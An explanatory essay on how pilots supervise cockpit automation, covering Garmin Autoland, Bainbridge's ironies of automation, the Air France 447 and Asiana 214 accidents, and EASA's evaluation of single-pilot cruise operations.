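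The first reported use of Garmin Autoland in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025, when it landed a Beechcraft King Air B200 at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. The twin-engined turboprop, built in 1984, had received the system only that February, according to King Air Magazine. Garmin confirmed that the landing succeeded (Thurber, 2025, *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*), and the FAA said the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control (ABC News, 2025, *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system*).

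Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* reports that two pilots were on board the King Air and conscious. Autoland had started itself after the cabin lost pressure at 23,000 feet, and after some initial confusion the pilots chose to leave it on and watch it because the flying conditions were complex. Early reports, including AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation*, wrongly described the pilot as incapacitated, which is also what the system's automatic radio calls had announced.

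The flight therefore showed that Autoland could pick an airport and land there in a real emergency. It did not test whether the system can recognise a pilot who has collapsed, and one landing is little evidence of how often it would fail. The pilots kept final authority and chose to leave the system in control. Controllers misunderstood the situation in the cockpit because the message could not indicate that a pilot was conscious but had decided not to fly.

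For the systems described here, the time a pilot has to override them ranges from an instant to several minutes, and false data can affect all of them:

| System | What starts it | Can the pilot override it? | How quickly? | What false data can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS resolution advisory | A predicted conflict with another aircraft | Yes, but the rules allow it only if following the advice would be unsafe | At once | Produce a needless or wrong instruction, or none |
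| Airbus hard limits | The aircraft nears a limit in normal law | Not with the stick; pilots can remove some protections by switching off data units | Seconds for a crew that knows the procedure, minutes for one that has to work it out | Push the nose down, or remove the protection |
| Boeing 777 soft limits | The aircraft nears a limit in normal mode | Yes, with more force or the disconnect switch | At once with force; seconds with the switch | Make the controls heavy at the wrong time, or remove the protection |
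| Original MCAS | One sensor shows a high angle of attack, with flaps up and autopilot off | Yes, with the thumb switch for a pause or the cut-out switches for good | At once for a pause; seconds for good, but only after a correct diagnosis | Push the nose down again and again |
| Redesigned MCAS | Both sensors show a high angle, under the same conditions | Yes, including with the column | At once | Switch MCAS off if the sensors disagree; push the nose down once if both are wrong alike |
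| Automatic emergency descent | Low cabin pressure and no response from the crew | Yes, by disconnecting the autopilot | Seconds, if a pilot is conscious | Start a needless descent, possibly towards other traffic |
| Garmin Autoland | A button, an unresponsive pilot or a loss of cabin pressure | Yes, by disconnecting the autopilot | Seconds, if a pilot is conscious | Start a needless diversion, or spoil the approach |

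## What happens to pilots who supervise automation

To override an automated system in time, a pilot has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is and still know how to fly without the system. Years of watching reliable automation may weaken all three abilities. The best-known argument that it does comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge that is mostly about process plants but takes some examples from cockpits.

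### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge describes designers who think human operators are unreliable and therefore automate as much of the job as they can. But designers can automate only what they can specify in advance, so the operator is left with the rest, which in practice means watching the automation and taking over when it cannot handle a situation.

Operators usually take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual. Automation tends to provide neither. Physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of how far and how fast to move a control. An operator who has lost that sense overcorrects, and then can't tell whether the system is responding oddly because of a fault or because of clumsy handling. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge mentioned a worry that the first people to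 supervise automated plants were relying on skills from earlier manual work, which later generations would not have.

Awareness also takes time to build. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process before taking charge. Someone who has to take over from a computer within seconds must act on very little information.

The remaining task, monitoring, is harder than it looks. Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on something that hardly ever changes. Alarms can detect problems instead, but someone still has to notice if an alarm fails. A person also cannot check every decision of a computer that uses more factors and works faster than they can. They can only judge whether the results seem acceptable, even though the designers may have chosen the computer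 because human judgement wasn't good enough.

She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on training.

The claim about monitoring is stronger than the evidence behind it. In Norman Mackworth's experiments of the 1940s, people watched a clock-like pointer for two hours and looked for occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, a clear but moderate decline in performance. Unlike Mackworth's subjects, pilots in the cruise have other work to do and a colleague to talk to.

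Bainbridge also cites evidence in favour of autopilots. In one study, people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in the complex setting of a cockpit simulator. In another, pilots with an autopilot planned further ahead during aircraft emergencies, presumably because it freed them to think. So her argument is about the tasks designers leave to people, and does not show that pilots should fly everything by hand.

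Bainbridge's argument does not depend on how the automation works. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply it to AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps with little human direction. They argue that supervising these agents wears down the abilities needed to supervise them, and that users who must approve action after action stop reading what they approve. This is a position paper, and it concerns office software more than cockpits. But the problem Bainbridge raised about checking a computer's decisions is harder to solve when the computer follows no written rules to check them against.

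### Four different failures

Researchers use several terms for what can go wrong when a person supervises automation, and accident reports often don't distinguish clearly between them. Suppose an aircraft is descending towards an airport surrounded by hills. A pilot has *mode confusion* if they think the autopilot will level off at 5,000 feet when it is in a mode that won't. A pilot shows *complacency* if they know the mode but haven't looked at the altimeter for several minutes because the autopilot always levels off. A pilot shows *automation bias* if they accept the computer's recommendation of a lower altitude although the chart shows a hill there. A pilot who takes over by hand without knowing where the hills are has *lost situation awareness*.

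Mode confusion is common even among experienced crews. In a survey that Earl Wiener published in 1989, 55% of Boeing 757 pilots said the automation still surprised them after more than a year of flying the type. Nadine Sarter and David Woods got similar answers from 135 pilots of a later 737. In 2007 Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens reported on 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots who flew a one-hour simulator scenario while a camera tracked their eyes. The pilots watched speed and altitude closely, but often didn't check the display of active modes after selecting one, and often missed changes that the automation made itself. Sometimes they looked at the display and still didn't grasp what the mode would do, so more attention alone would not have solved the problem.

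Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published the classic experiment on complacency in 1993. They gave 24 people with no flying experience a simplified flight task, with two jobs to do by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and fixed faults. People caught about 33% of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when its reliability kept changing. In a second experiment, people whose only job was monitoring caught nearly all the missed faults. This kind of complacency comes from dividing attention, so it should be worst when a pilot is busy.

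Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki later objected to the label "complacent". Someone who rarely checks a very reliable system may be using their attention sensibly, and will still occasionally miss a rare failure. To call a pilot complacent, an investigator would have to show that the pilot checked less often than was sensible, which is difficult when the only evidence is the accident.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied automation bias by comparing students who had a computer aid with students who did the same monitoring task without one. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though other instruments contradicted it and the researchers had told them those instruments were fully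 reliable. Mosier and Skitka had also tested airline pilots, who shut down an engine after a false fire message that no other instrument supported. Some later remembered supporting signs that had not been there.

In a follow-up, crews of two pilots did no better than pilots working alone. A second pilot is poor at catching shared errors, such as a false message. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. They concluded that simple practice does not remove complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

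Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied situation awareness in 1995 by having people choose driving routes with five levels of computer help, from none to full automation. When the computer failed, those who had relied on full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked manually. They had seen the same information but understood it less well. People with intermediate levels of help understood it better than those with full automation.

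In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people coped less well when it failed, particularly if it had been choosing actions as well as supplying information. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning looked for this trade-off among professional operators in realistic nuclear control-room simulations and did not find it. Laboratory tasks that a student learns in an hour may exaggerate how quickly a trained person loses track of what is happening.

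### Air France 447

On the night of 31 May 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. This account follows the final report by the French investigators, the BEA. At about 02:00 UTC, as the aircraft approached a belt of tropical storms, the captain went to rest and left two co-pilots in the cockpit without instructions for crossing it. The pilot flying, in the right-hand seat, had 2,936 flying hours. The pilot monitoring had 6,547 and far more experience on the A330, but the captain had implicitly put the less experienced man in charge.

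Ice crystals then blocked the probes that measure airspeed.

| Time | Aircraft and instruments | Pilots |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | The autopilot and autothrust disconnect. The left-hand speed reading drops from about 275 knots to 60. The controls change from normal to alternate law, which no longer prevents a stall. | The pilot flying takes the controls, corrects a roll and pulls the nose up. |
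| 02:10:16 | The stall warning has already sounded twice, briefly. The nose is rising to 11 degrees. | The pilot monitoring says they have lost the speeds, then reads out a series of fault messages. |
| By 02:10:36 | The aircraft has climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute. The left-hand speed reading is correct again. | The pilot monitoring asks several times for a descent. The pilot flying lowers the nose, but too little. |
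| 02:10:51 | The stall warning starts again and continues for 54 seconds. | The pilot flying selects full thrust and keeps pulling up. The pilot monitoring is calling the captain. |
| About 02:11:10 | The aircraft peaks near 38,000 feet. All the speed readings soon agree. | Neither pilot mentions a stall. |
| 02:11:37 | The aircraft is rolling left. | The pilot monitoring takes control, and the pilot flying takes it back almost at once. Neither announces the second change. |
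| 02:11:42 | The aircraft is falling through 35,000 feet at about 10,000 feet a minute. The stall warning stops. | The captain returns. |
| About 02:12:17 | The stall warning starts again. | The pilot flying has pushed the nose down. |
| 02:13:32 | The aircraft is nearing 10,000 feet. | Shortly afterwards both pilots move their sidesticks at the same time. |
| 02:14:28 | The recording ends as the aircraft reaches the sea, with its nose 16 degrees up. | |

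The fall ended less than four and a half minutes after the first disconnection, and nobody survived. The false speed readings had lasted at most 61 seconds. The pilot monitoring had prolonged them by switching the right-hand display to another data source just as its original source was about to recover.

The stall warning misled the crew. The computers treated angle-of-attack readings as invalid whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots, so the warning stopped in the deepest part of the stall. Pushing the nose down was correct, but it made the readings valid and set the warning off again. At least twice, the pilot flying responded by pulling up, and the warning stopped.

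The accident fits parts of Bainbridge's argument closely. Automation had done nearly all of the crew's flying at cruising altitude, and neither co-pilot had trained at that height in hand-flying or in handling unreliable airspeed. They took over within a second or two, during a fault, with little idea why. The BEA also thinks the slow pace of the cruise made the alarm more of a shock, though it regards that surprise as normal for any crew.

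Both co-pilots lost situation awareness mostly after the automation had stopped, so long hours of passive watching cannot fully explain it. They had been discussing the weather and changing course minutes before it stopped. Complacency also explains little, since they noticed the disconnection at once and the missing speed readings about ten seconds later.

There is some evidence of mode confusion. The pilot monitoring called out the change to alternate law, but the pilot flying may not have understood that the aircraft could now stall. The flight director's steering bars also disappeared and came back in a different mode, indicating a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. Nobody called out this mode change. The BEA considers it likely that the pilot flying tried to follow the bars, in which case automation bias contributed too. These are inferences from his control movements, because he never said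 what he was trying to do.

The BEA gives many causes that have little to do with the effects of supervision. The crew received no message that the airspeeds were unreliable. A pilot cannot easily see what the other pilot is doing with a sidestick. The captain had left the chain of command unclear. Airbus, Air France and the authorities knew about the icing, and Air France had begun replacing the probes. But neither the companies nor the authorities had recognised that crews in earlier incidents were not using the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

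Those earlier incidents are the best test of any simple explanation. Other crews also lost their airspeed readings in the cruise, failed to apply the emergency procedure and often doubted the stall warning, yet they did not stray far from their flight path. They faced the same weaknesses in training and design, and the outcome depended on whether someone pulled the nose up and held it there.

### Asiana 214

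Asiana Airlines flight 214 crashed in clear weather, and nothing was wrong with the aircraft. On 6 July 2013 the Boeing 777 was approaching San Francisco from Seoul with 307 people on board. The radio beam that marks the descent slope was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent by eye, using lights beside the runway. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was still training on the 777. According to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a presentation by its investigators, he had never flown such an approach in a 777 outside a simulator and felt stressed about it. His instructor, in the other seat, was supervising a trainee for the first time. A third pilot watched from behind.

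About 14 nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was slightly high. The crew accepted a controller's instruction to hold 180 knots until five miles out, then managed the descent badly and were well above the proper slope at five miles. AIN's *Asiana 214* reports that they had already set 3,000 feet as the altitude to climb to if they had to go around.

To descend faster, the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change, which takes the aircraft to the selected altitude. That altitude was 3,000 feet and the aircraft was already below it, so it began to climb. With a little over a minute left, he disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The autothrottle then switched to a mode called HOLD, in which it leaves the levers where the pilot has put them and does not control speed. The display showed the change, but none of the three pilots noticed it.

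On older aircraft, the NTSB investigator Roger Cox explains, pilots had to disengage the autothrottle before they could briefly adjust the thrust. HOLD lets them move the levers without doing so. But on this approach the levers stayed at idle, and the autothrottle would no longer add power.

The crew then nearly corrected the mistake by accident. Asiana pilots had an informal habit on visual approaches of turning both flight directors off and then turning the one for the instructor or monitoring pilot back on. If both had been off at the same time, even briefly, the autothrottle would have returned to controlling speed and held 137 knots, but the crew switched them in an order that always left one on.

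At 500 feet, about half a minute before impact, the aircraft was only slightly above the approach slope and exactly at its target speed of 137 knots, but the speed was falling rapidly. The engines were at idle, and the aircraft was sinking at 1,200 feet a minute instead of about 700. Under Asiana's rules, either the idle engines or the sink rate should have led the crew to go around.

The pilots recognised at about 200 feet that they were low and slow, but did not go around. The instructor called "speed" at about 90 feet and 110 knots, then added power. According to AIN, the call for power came seven seconds before impact, the stall warning about three seconds later, and the call to go around 1.5 seconds before impact. The speed had dropped to 103 knots. The tail struck the seawall in front of the runway and broke off, and three passengers died.

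The Asiana crash is a much clearer case of mode confusion than Air France 447. The trainee told investigators he thought the autothrottle was "always working", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Pilot in Asiana crash was 'very concerned' about routine landing*. The NTSB says in its accident report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014), that he misunderstood both HOLD and the function that normally engages the autothrottle when the speed gets too low. That function did not work in HOLD.

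Asiana blamed the design, with some justification. During certification of the Boeing 787, whose autothrottle shared this gap, an FAA test pilot and EASA had raised concerns about it. The NTSB included the crew's handling of the descent and their failure to watch the speed in the probable cause, and listed the system's complexity and its poor description in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training as contributing factors. That distinction seems too sharp, because a pilot who believes a machine is holding the speed has less reason to check it.

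Some evidence also points to complacency. The NTSB attributes the poor monitoring to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. Like the people in Parasuraman's experiment, the crew were busy and trusted a normally reliable system. Automation bias hardly applies, since no computer gave the crew wrong advice. The aircraft's low-speed alert was designed for the cruise and came too late to help so near the ground.

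Other causes would have mattered even without an autothrottle. The trainee had too little practice at visual approaches, the instructor stepped in late, and the crew did not make the mode-change callouts Asiana required. Asiana also encouraged its pilots to use as much automation as possible, and they usually left the autopilot on down to 1,000 feet. The NTSB thought that with more hand-flying practice the trainee would probably have noticed the falling speed and added power.

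### What the FAA's working group found

Two months after the Asiana crash, a working group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and researchers published a study for the FAA on how pilots use flight path systems. The group examined 46 accidents and major incidents, 734 voluntary reports, and observers' notes from more than 9,000 ordinary flights. It found that pilots sometimes relied too much on automated systems and hesitated to intervene, and that mode confusion and programming mistakes persisted despite better training and design. According to an Associated Press report on a 2011 draft, pilots had trouble with hand-flying or made mistakes with automated controls in more than 60% of the accidents. Like the NTSB's 1994 figures, that percentage excludes flights that ended safely.

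The observers' notes also showed that crews dealt with some kind of aircraft malfunction on roughly one normal flight in five, and the group's first finding was that pilots regularly prevent problems from becoming dangerous. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) similarly argues that engineers across the field tend to treat human variability as a liability to eliminate, although their own procedures and automation would rarely work without people adapting them.

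The response has been slow and mostly about training. A November 2013 rule required American airlines to train pilots in monitoring as well as hand-flying, and gave them several years to comply. The FAA's circular on flight path management, which adopted many of the group's recommendations, came out nine years after the study and is only advisory. A 2013 design rule requires cockpit equipment on new aircraft types to behave predictably and help crews manage their errors, but it did not require airlines to change the aircraft they already had.

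### Has automation made flying safer?

After the Asiana investigation, the NTSB's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said the crew had relied too much on systems they did not fully understand. But he also said that "Automation has made aviation safer" (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2014). The long-term accident record is consistent with that. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted one accident for every 456,000 flights in 2011–2015 and one for every 810,000 in 2020–2024. In 2024 there were seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights. Deaths vary much more from year to year because one crash can dominate the total. For example, the Air India accident at Ahmedabad in June 2025 killed 260 people.

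Airbus sorts jets into four generations: the early jets, those with better autopilots, those with electronic displays and flight management systems, and those with fly-by-wire and envelope protection. In its statistics, each generation has a lower fatal accident rate than the one before. For accidents in which the crew lost control of the aircraft, the fourth generation's rate is at least 75% lower than the third's.

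Airbus sells fourth-generation aircraft. Much else changed along with the cockpit. Newer jets have more reliable engines and systems that warn of collisions and terrain. They entered service when crews already had better training, weather information and navigation aids. Richer airlines with better maintenance tend to buy them first, while old aircraft often end up with operators that have less money and fly to worse airports.

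Comparing aircraft of the same era removes some of these differences. The 737 models that Boeing introduced in the late 1990s have a flight management system and a modern autopilot but conventional controls without hard limits. In Boeing's annual statistics, they have roughly the same rate of destroyed aircraft as the Airbus A320 family, around 0.2 per million departures. This suggests envelope protection has a smaller effect on overall safety than the comparison between generations implies, though it may still prevent particular kinds of accident. The comparison is little help in judging autopilots and flight management systems, because both families have them. The 737 MAX had two fatal crashes in its first half million or so flights, a far worse record than that of the older 737s it replaced.

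Accident counts can also make pilots look less reliable than they are, for the reason Bainbridge gave. Suppose automation resolves the 990 easiest of 1,000 dangerous situations and hands the other ten to the crews. If the crews prevent an accident in nine of those ten, investigators will find that pilot error played a part in the only accident. The automation will have a perfect record, but the figures will not show whether it could have handled any of the ten.

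## Proposals to fly with one pilot at the controls

Several manufacturers want regulators to allow airliners to fly with one pilot at the controls during the cruise. In June 2025 a study for EASA concluded that nobody could yet demonstrate that this would be as safe as flying with two. Airliners' safety record comes from flights with two pilots on duty, so it can't be used to judge how one pilot would manage with the same automation.

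### Controlled rest, eMCO and SiPO

On an ordinary flight, one pilot already flies alone while the other goes to the toilet or takes controlled rest. Controlled rest is for unexpected tiredness, so the airline can't count on it when planning how long the crew will work.

Under extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), an airliner would have two pilots at the controls for take-off and landing, but in the cruise one would be scheduled to fly alone while the other slept. Each solo segment is expected to last 120 to 150 minutes, according to *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025). Single-pilot operations (SiPO) would have only one pilot on board.

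| | Controlled rest | eMCO | SiPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots on board | Two | Two | One |
| Time with one pilot on duty | Up to 45 minutes, plus 20 for the other to recover | One or more planned segments of 120 to 150 minutes | The whole flight |
| Where the other pilot is | In the cockpit seat | In the seat or a rest area | Not on board |
| European position | Allowed | Not allowed | Allowed only in some small aircraft |

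Pilots fly some small jets alone. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) lists examples including the Cessna Citation 525, the Pilatus PC-24 and the HondaJet, whose certificates allow one pilot if equipment such as the autopilot is working. But regulators accept a lower standard of safety in small aircraft, partly because a crash would kill fewer people. Success with one pilot in a nine-seat jet therefore doesn't show that the practice would be safe enough in an airliner with 300 passengers.

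### The manufacturers' case for eMCO

The proposals are commercially attractive because planned sleep could let two pilots do a flight that now needs three or four. European and British rules limit a two-pilot crew to a duty period of 13 hours, counted from when they report for work. A third pilot and a good bunk can raise the limit to 16 hours. The flight from Singapore to London takes about 13 hours, so it exceeds the two-pilot limit once preparation is included.

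Supporters argue that having one pilot at the controls during cruise could be safe because cruise is the quietest part of the flight. The solo segment would start only if the autopilot was working, the aircraft had no significant faults, and no storms or closed airspace were expected ahead. If something went wrong, the pilot flying would end the segment and wake the other pilot. Planned rest might also be better than having two tired pilots fly through the night together.

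Airbus has accepted that flying with one pilot at the controls would require a more capable cockpit than today's. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck list its design aims from a 2022 presentation, which include managing a drowsy or incapacitated pilot, reducing workload, giving more help with failures, guarding against mistakes and allowing a safe toilet break. Reuters reported in 2021 that Airbus and Cathay Pacific were working towards flying the A350 with one pilot at the controls during cruise from 2025, but regulators had not approved it by the end of that year. Dassault has pursued the same idea for its Falcon 10X business jet.

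In the EASA study, Zon and Roelen doubted that airlines would save money. They examined an airline's costs one by one and found that eMCO would leave most of them unchanged. Airlines would have to pay for new training and procedures, and manufacturers would have to develop expensive systems. But Zon and Roelen assumed that the limits on pilots' working hours would stay the same. They acknowledge that extending those hours is the main source of the savings, so their finding is of little use for estimating what airlines would gain if regulators relaxed the limits.

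### NASA's earlier experiments

American researchers started with the more ambitious question of whether someone on the ground could replace the second pilot. NASA held a technical meeting on single-pilot airliners in 2012 and then ran a series of simulator experiments. In the first, Joel Lachter and colleagues put the two pilots of each crew in separate rooms. The pilots could still complete their flights, but they preferred to sit together.

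In the next experiment, 18 crews flew difficult scenarios in three arrangements: with both pilots in the cockpit, with one of them at a ground station, and with one at a ground station and special tools for sharing information. The pilots rated the remote arrangements fairly well but again preferred the normal cockpit.

The joint NASA and FAA experiment tested another 18 crews, or 36 airline pilots, in a Boeing 737-800 simulator. The pilots overcame every failure even when they flew alone, but they reported a higher workload when solo. The experiment used current equipment, so better support might reduce that extra workload. However, the pilots were alert and rested. NASA's experiments didn't test how a pilot copes with a failure minutes after waking up, which extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) would sometimes require.

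### How the European study worked

EASA asked two research centres, NLR in the Netherlands and DLR in Germany, to judge whether eMCO could be as safe as normal two-pilot flying, in which one pilot occasionally takes a controlled rest. The researchers reviewed earlier work, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. They then examined what the second pilot's absence would change in a list of events, from a routine radio call to an engine failure.

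*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) describes the A320 experiment, which studied tiredness and sleep inertia, the impaired thinking that follows waking. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) reports the results of the A350 experiment, which studied workload and decisions.

| | A320 experiment | A350 experiment |
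|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5 crews (10 pilots) | 9 crews (18 pilots) |
| Pilot flying alone | Captain | Usually a first officer |
| Resting pilot | First officer, asleep in the cockpit seat | Captain, awake outside the simulator |
| Events | Airport closure, then an engine fire | A sick passenger; in a separate flight, two hydraulic failures |

### The wrong airport

In the first A350 scenario, on a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires, a passenger felt dizzy, lost consciousness, seemed to recover and then had a heart attack. Meanwhile, strong winds closed Lisbon's airport, the most obvious place to land. The pilot flying had to decide when the situation was serious enough to call the captain back.

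Four of the nine pilots called their resting colleague after the first or second call from the cabin crew. The other five waited until a doctor on board asked for an immediate landing. Pilots who called early tended to have less work, because they could share the decision. Worryingly, some participants said they would probably wait longer on a real flight, because waking a colleague could upset the rest plan for the remaining hours.

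Three of the pilots who waited chose a new destination before the captain returned. The captains agreed with two of the choices. The third pilot headed for Lisbon because he had overlooked its closure, and when the captain returned, he too asked for radar guidance to Lisbon. About five minutes after the captain sat down, the pilots began to brief each other, and the pilot flying realised his error during the briefing. They diverted to Faro instead.

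Zon and Roelen use this case to show how vulnerable one person's decisions are without a cross-check. It also shows that a second pilot needs time and accurate information to cross-check a decision. In another crew, the returning captain first chose Lisbon, having missed the closure notice. Crews with two pilots on duty make such mistakes too. The experiment had no comparison group of normal crews, so it can't show how much more often a solo pilot would make them.

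### How long one pilot is effectively alone

The second A350 scenario, on a flight from Munich to San Francisco, began with an overheating hydraulic system. This was an agreed reason to end the solo segment, so the pilot flying pressed a button to call the captain. When the captain reached his seat, a second hydraulic system started losing fluid. Under the experiment's rules, he could not act or join in decisions until 15 minutes after the call, to allow for sleep inertia.

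The table applies this scenario to an imagined eMCO flight with one pilot asleep. The one minute for waking and the four minutes for the briefing are assumptions. The three minutes to reach the seat are typical of the experiment.

| Minutes after first failure | Pilot flying | Resting pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starts the checklist and presses the call button | Asleep |
| 1 | Shuts down the overheating system's pumps | Wakes up |
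| 4 | Starts a second checklist when another hydraulic system fails | Sits down but may only watch |
| 4 to 16 | Deals with both failures, talks to the controller and looks for a long enough runway | Studies the displays |
| 16 | Starts the briefing | Finishes the 15-minute recovery period |
| 20 | Shares the work and the choice of airport | Takes over as pilot monitoring |
| 36 | Continues towards the chosen airport | Should be free of sleep inertia by now |

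The pilot flying is alone for only four minutes but has no partner fit to work for about twenty. Zon and Roelen, drawing on earlier research, put the upper limit for sleep inertia at 35 minutes. If the other pilot needed that long to recover, the wait would be closer to forty. Many people recover sooner, and the impairment usually fades fastest at the start. It tends to be worse after deep sleep or in the middle of the night, when long-haul crews often rest.

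Two pilots on duty could share this work from the first minute. In the experiment, the pilots flying gave their mental workload a median rating of 7.9 out of 10 while they were without a working partner, compared with 3.0 in the flight with the sick passenger. The ratings for the hydraulic failures ranged from 0 to 10, so some pilots found the task easy while others found it as demanding as the scale allowed.

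Real crews might not wait so long. Six of the nine returning captains broke the 15-minute rule after the hydraulic failures by entering data or joining in decisions. Pilots told the researchers that a fixed waiting time was unrealistic, particularly for a captain who is responsible for the outcome. But people who have just woken up are poor judges of their own fitness. These captains had not slept, so their useful early help doesn't show that a groggy captain would help as well. The researchers also controlled how quickly the captains returned, and a pilot getting out of a bunk might take longer.

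Some emergencies leave a newly woken pilot no time to recover from sleep inertia. After a rapid loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds. A sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask in that time. Zon and Roelen assume that in a fire the pilot flying would ask the other pilot for help immediately, even if that pilot was still groggy.

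### The engine fire

The A320 experiment tested pilots who had actually slept. The crews arrived at three in the morning after less than four hours' sleep, and the first officer rested in the cockpit seat while the captain flew. Three crews ended this segment after 67 minutes, when they learned that their destination had closed, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews completed the planned 150 minutes and had the same engine fire about 40 minutes afterwards.

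Both groups dealt with the urgent steps at about the same speed. On average, the crews with a newly woken pilot released the first fire extinguisher after 1.2 minutes and the second after 2.0, compared with 1.0 and 1.8 minutes for the other crews. The crews with a newly woken pilot took longer to clear the fire warning from the display, mainly because one crew needed 11 minutes, but that step wasn't urgent.

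This result is less reassuring than it first appears. In one of the three crews, the first officer judged himself unfit to act, so the captain did the work of both pilots and checked his own work. Another captain had slowed down after the airport closure to give his colleague time to wake up. Every first officer was already awake when the fire started, because the closure had woken him. In the two crews with usable sleep recordings, he had woken from light sleep about four minutes earlier. Fischer and colleagues mainly measured speed, but they note that sleep inertia generally affects accuracy more. It might impair a difficult choice of airport more than a well-practised fire drill.

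The captains flying alone may have been a bigger concern. Four of the five reported high fatigue during the solo segment, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The early start contributed, and the experiment did not allow the coffee and snacks they would normally use to stay awake. The researchers did not test crews flying the same hours with two pilots on duty, so they can't say how much of the fatigue came from being alone. But if an emergency occurred during eMCO, one pilot could be groggy and the other exhausted.

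Most participants thought 150 minutes was too long, partly because the pilot flying could not leave the seat. Zon and Roelen put the average time between toilet breaks at a little over two hours. They warn that a pilot with an urgent need might have to hand over control before the other is fully awake.

### Can a machine notice that a pilot is incapacitated?

On a normal flight, pilots informally monitor each other. In a 1971 simulator study, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated, with times ranging from 30 seconds to four minutes. Zon and Roelen treat that average as the standard for anything that replaces this monitoring, so a machine would have to meet it while the only other pilot was asleep.

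The researchers considered several methods:

- Cameras can measure how often a pilot's eyes close, which helps to detect drowsiness, but sunglasses and changing light may interfere.
- Sensors on the body can record the heart or brain, but pilots are unlikely to accept wearing them or sharing the data.
- Software can look for missing or illogical inputs, but a healthy pilot in the cruise may touch nothing for a long time.
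- The cockpit can ask the pilot to respond at intervals, as some trains do, but this can interrupt other work or produce false alarms.
- Cabin crew can visit the cockpit, perhaps every 15 minutes, but cargo flights usually have no cabin crew.

With visits every 15 minutes, a collapse at a random moment would go unnoticed for an average of seven and a half minutes, five times as long as in the 1971 study. The researchers found no single device that could detect every kind of incapacitation. A human colleague can notice pale skin or a confused answer and ask a follow-up question.

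False alarms make the problem harder because real collapses are so rare. Under the 1% rule, a pilot at the medical limit has about a 1.1 in a million chance of sudden incapacitation in any hour. A detector that raised a false alarm only once in 10,000 hours would still produce about 90 false alarms for every real collapse. Each false alarm would wake the resting pilot and might prompt them to take control from a healthy colleague.

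Milder problems are much more common. Pilots in the study's survey reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 flight hours. The figure is rough, because the survey didn't define the term and the answers probably included severe tiredness. It still suggests that a good detector would mostly pick up drowsiness, and that a system built only to recognise a collapse would miss most of the problems a colleague now notices.

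If the pilot at the controls collapsed, the aircraft would have to detect it and keep flying safely until the other pilot arrived. If detection took 90 seconds and the other pilot needed four minutes to wake up and reach the seat, nobody would be in charge for five and a half minutes. The autopilot can usually hold a steady cruise for that long, but the newly woken pilot would then have to take command and work alone for the rest of the flight.

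A detector that checks for closed eyes or missing inputs would not flag a pilot who intends harm, because that pilot would be healthy and active. During an eMCO segment, that pilot could be alone at the controls for up to two and a half hours, much longer than the Germanwings co-pilot was. Zon and Roelen also point out that in a security emergency, a pilot in a rest area outside the cockpit might not be able to get back in.

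### What "cannot be demonstrated" means

Zon and Roelen conclude that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". The main gaps they identify are in detecting incapacitation, replacing the cross-check and coping with sleep inertia. Their conclusion is about the evidence and does not show that eMCO would cause more accidents.

To show that eMCO was unsafe, researchers would need to estimate how often it would lead to an accident and find that the rate was higher than with two pilots at the controls. The experiments were far too small to show that eMCO was either safe or unsafe. Even if nine crews out of nine handled an emergency perfectly, the true failure rate could be as high as 28%, because at that rate nine crews would all succeed about one time in twenty. With three crews, it could be 63%. DLR wanted ten crews for the A320 experiment, each flying both versions,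 but found only five in ten months of recruiting. Niedermeier and Buch say that their experiment could identify hazards but not measure how likely they were.

The other large gap is that the experiments used simulators of existing cockpits. Manufacturers told the researchers that eMCO aircraft would monitor the pilot and provide extra support, but did not explain how these systems would work or how well. Airbus could object that the experiments tested eMCO without the technology designed to make it safe. That does limit the result, but a regulator can't rely on a system that nobody has described or tested.

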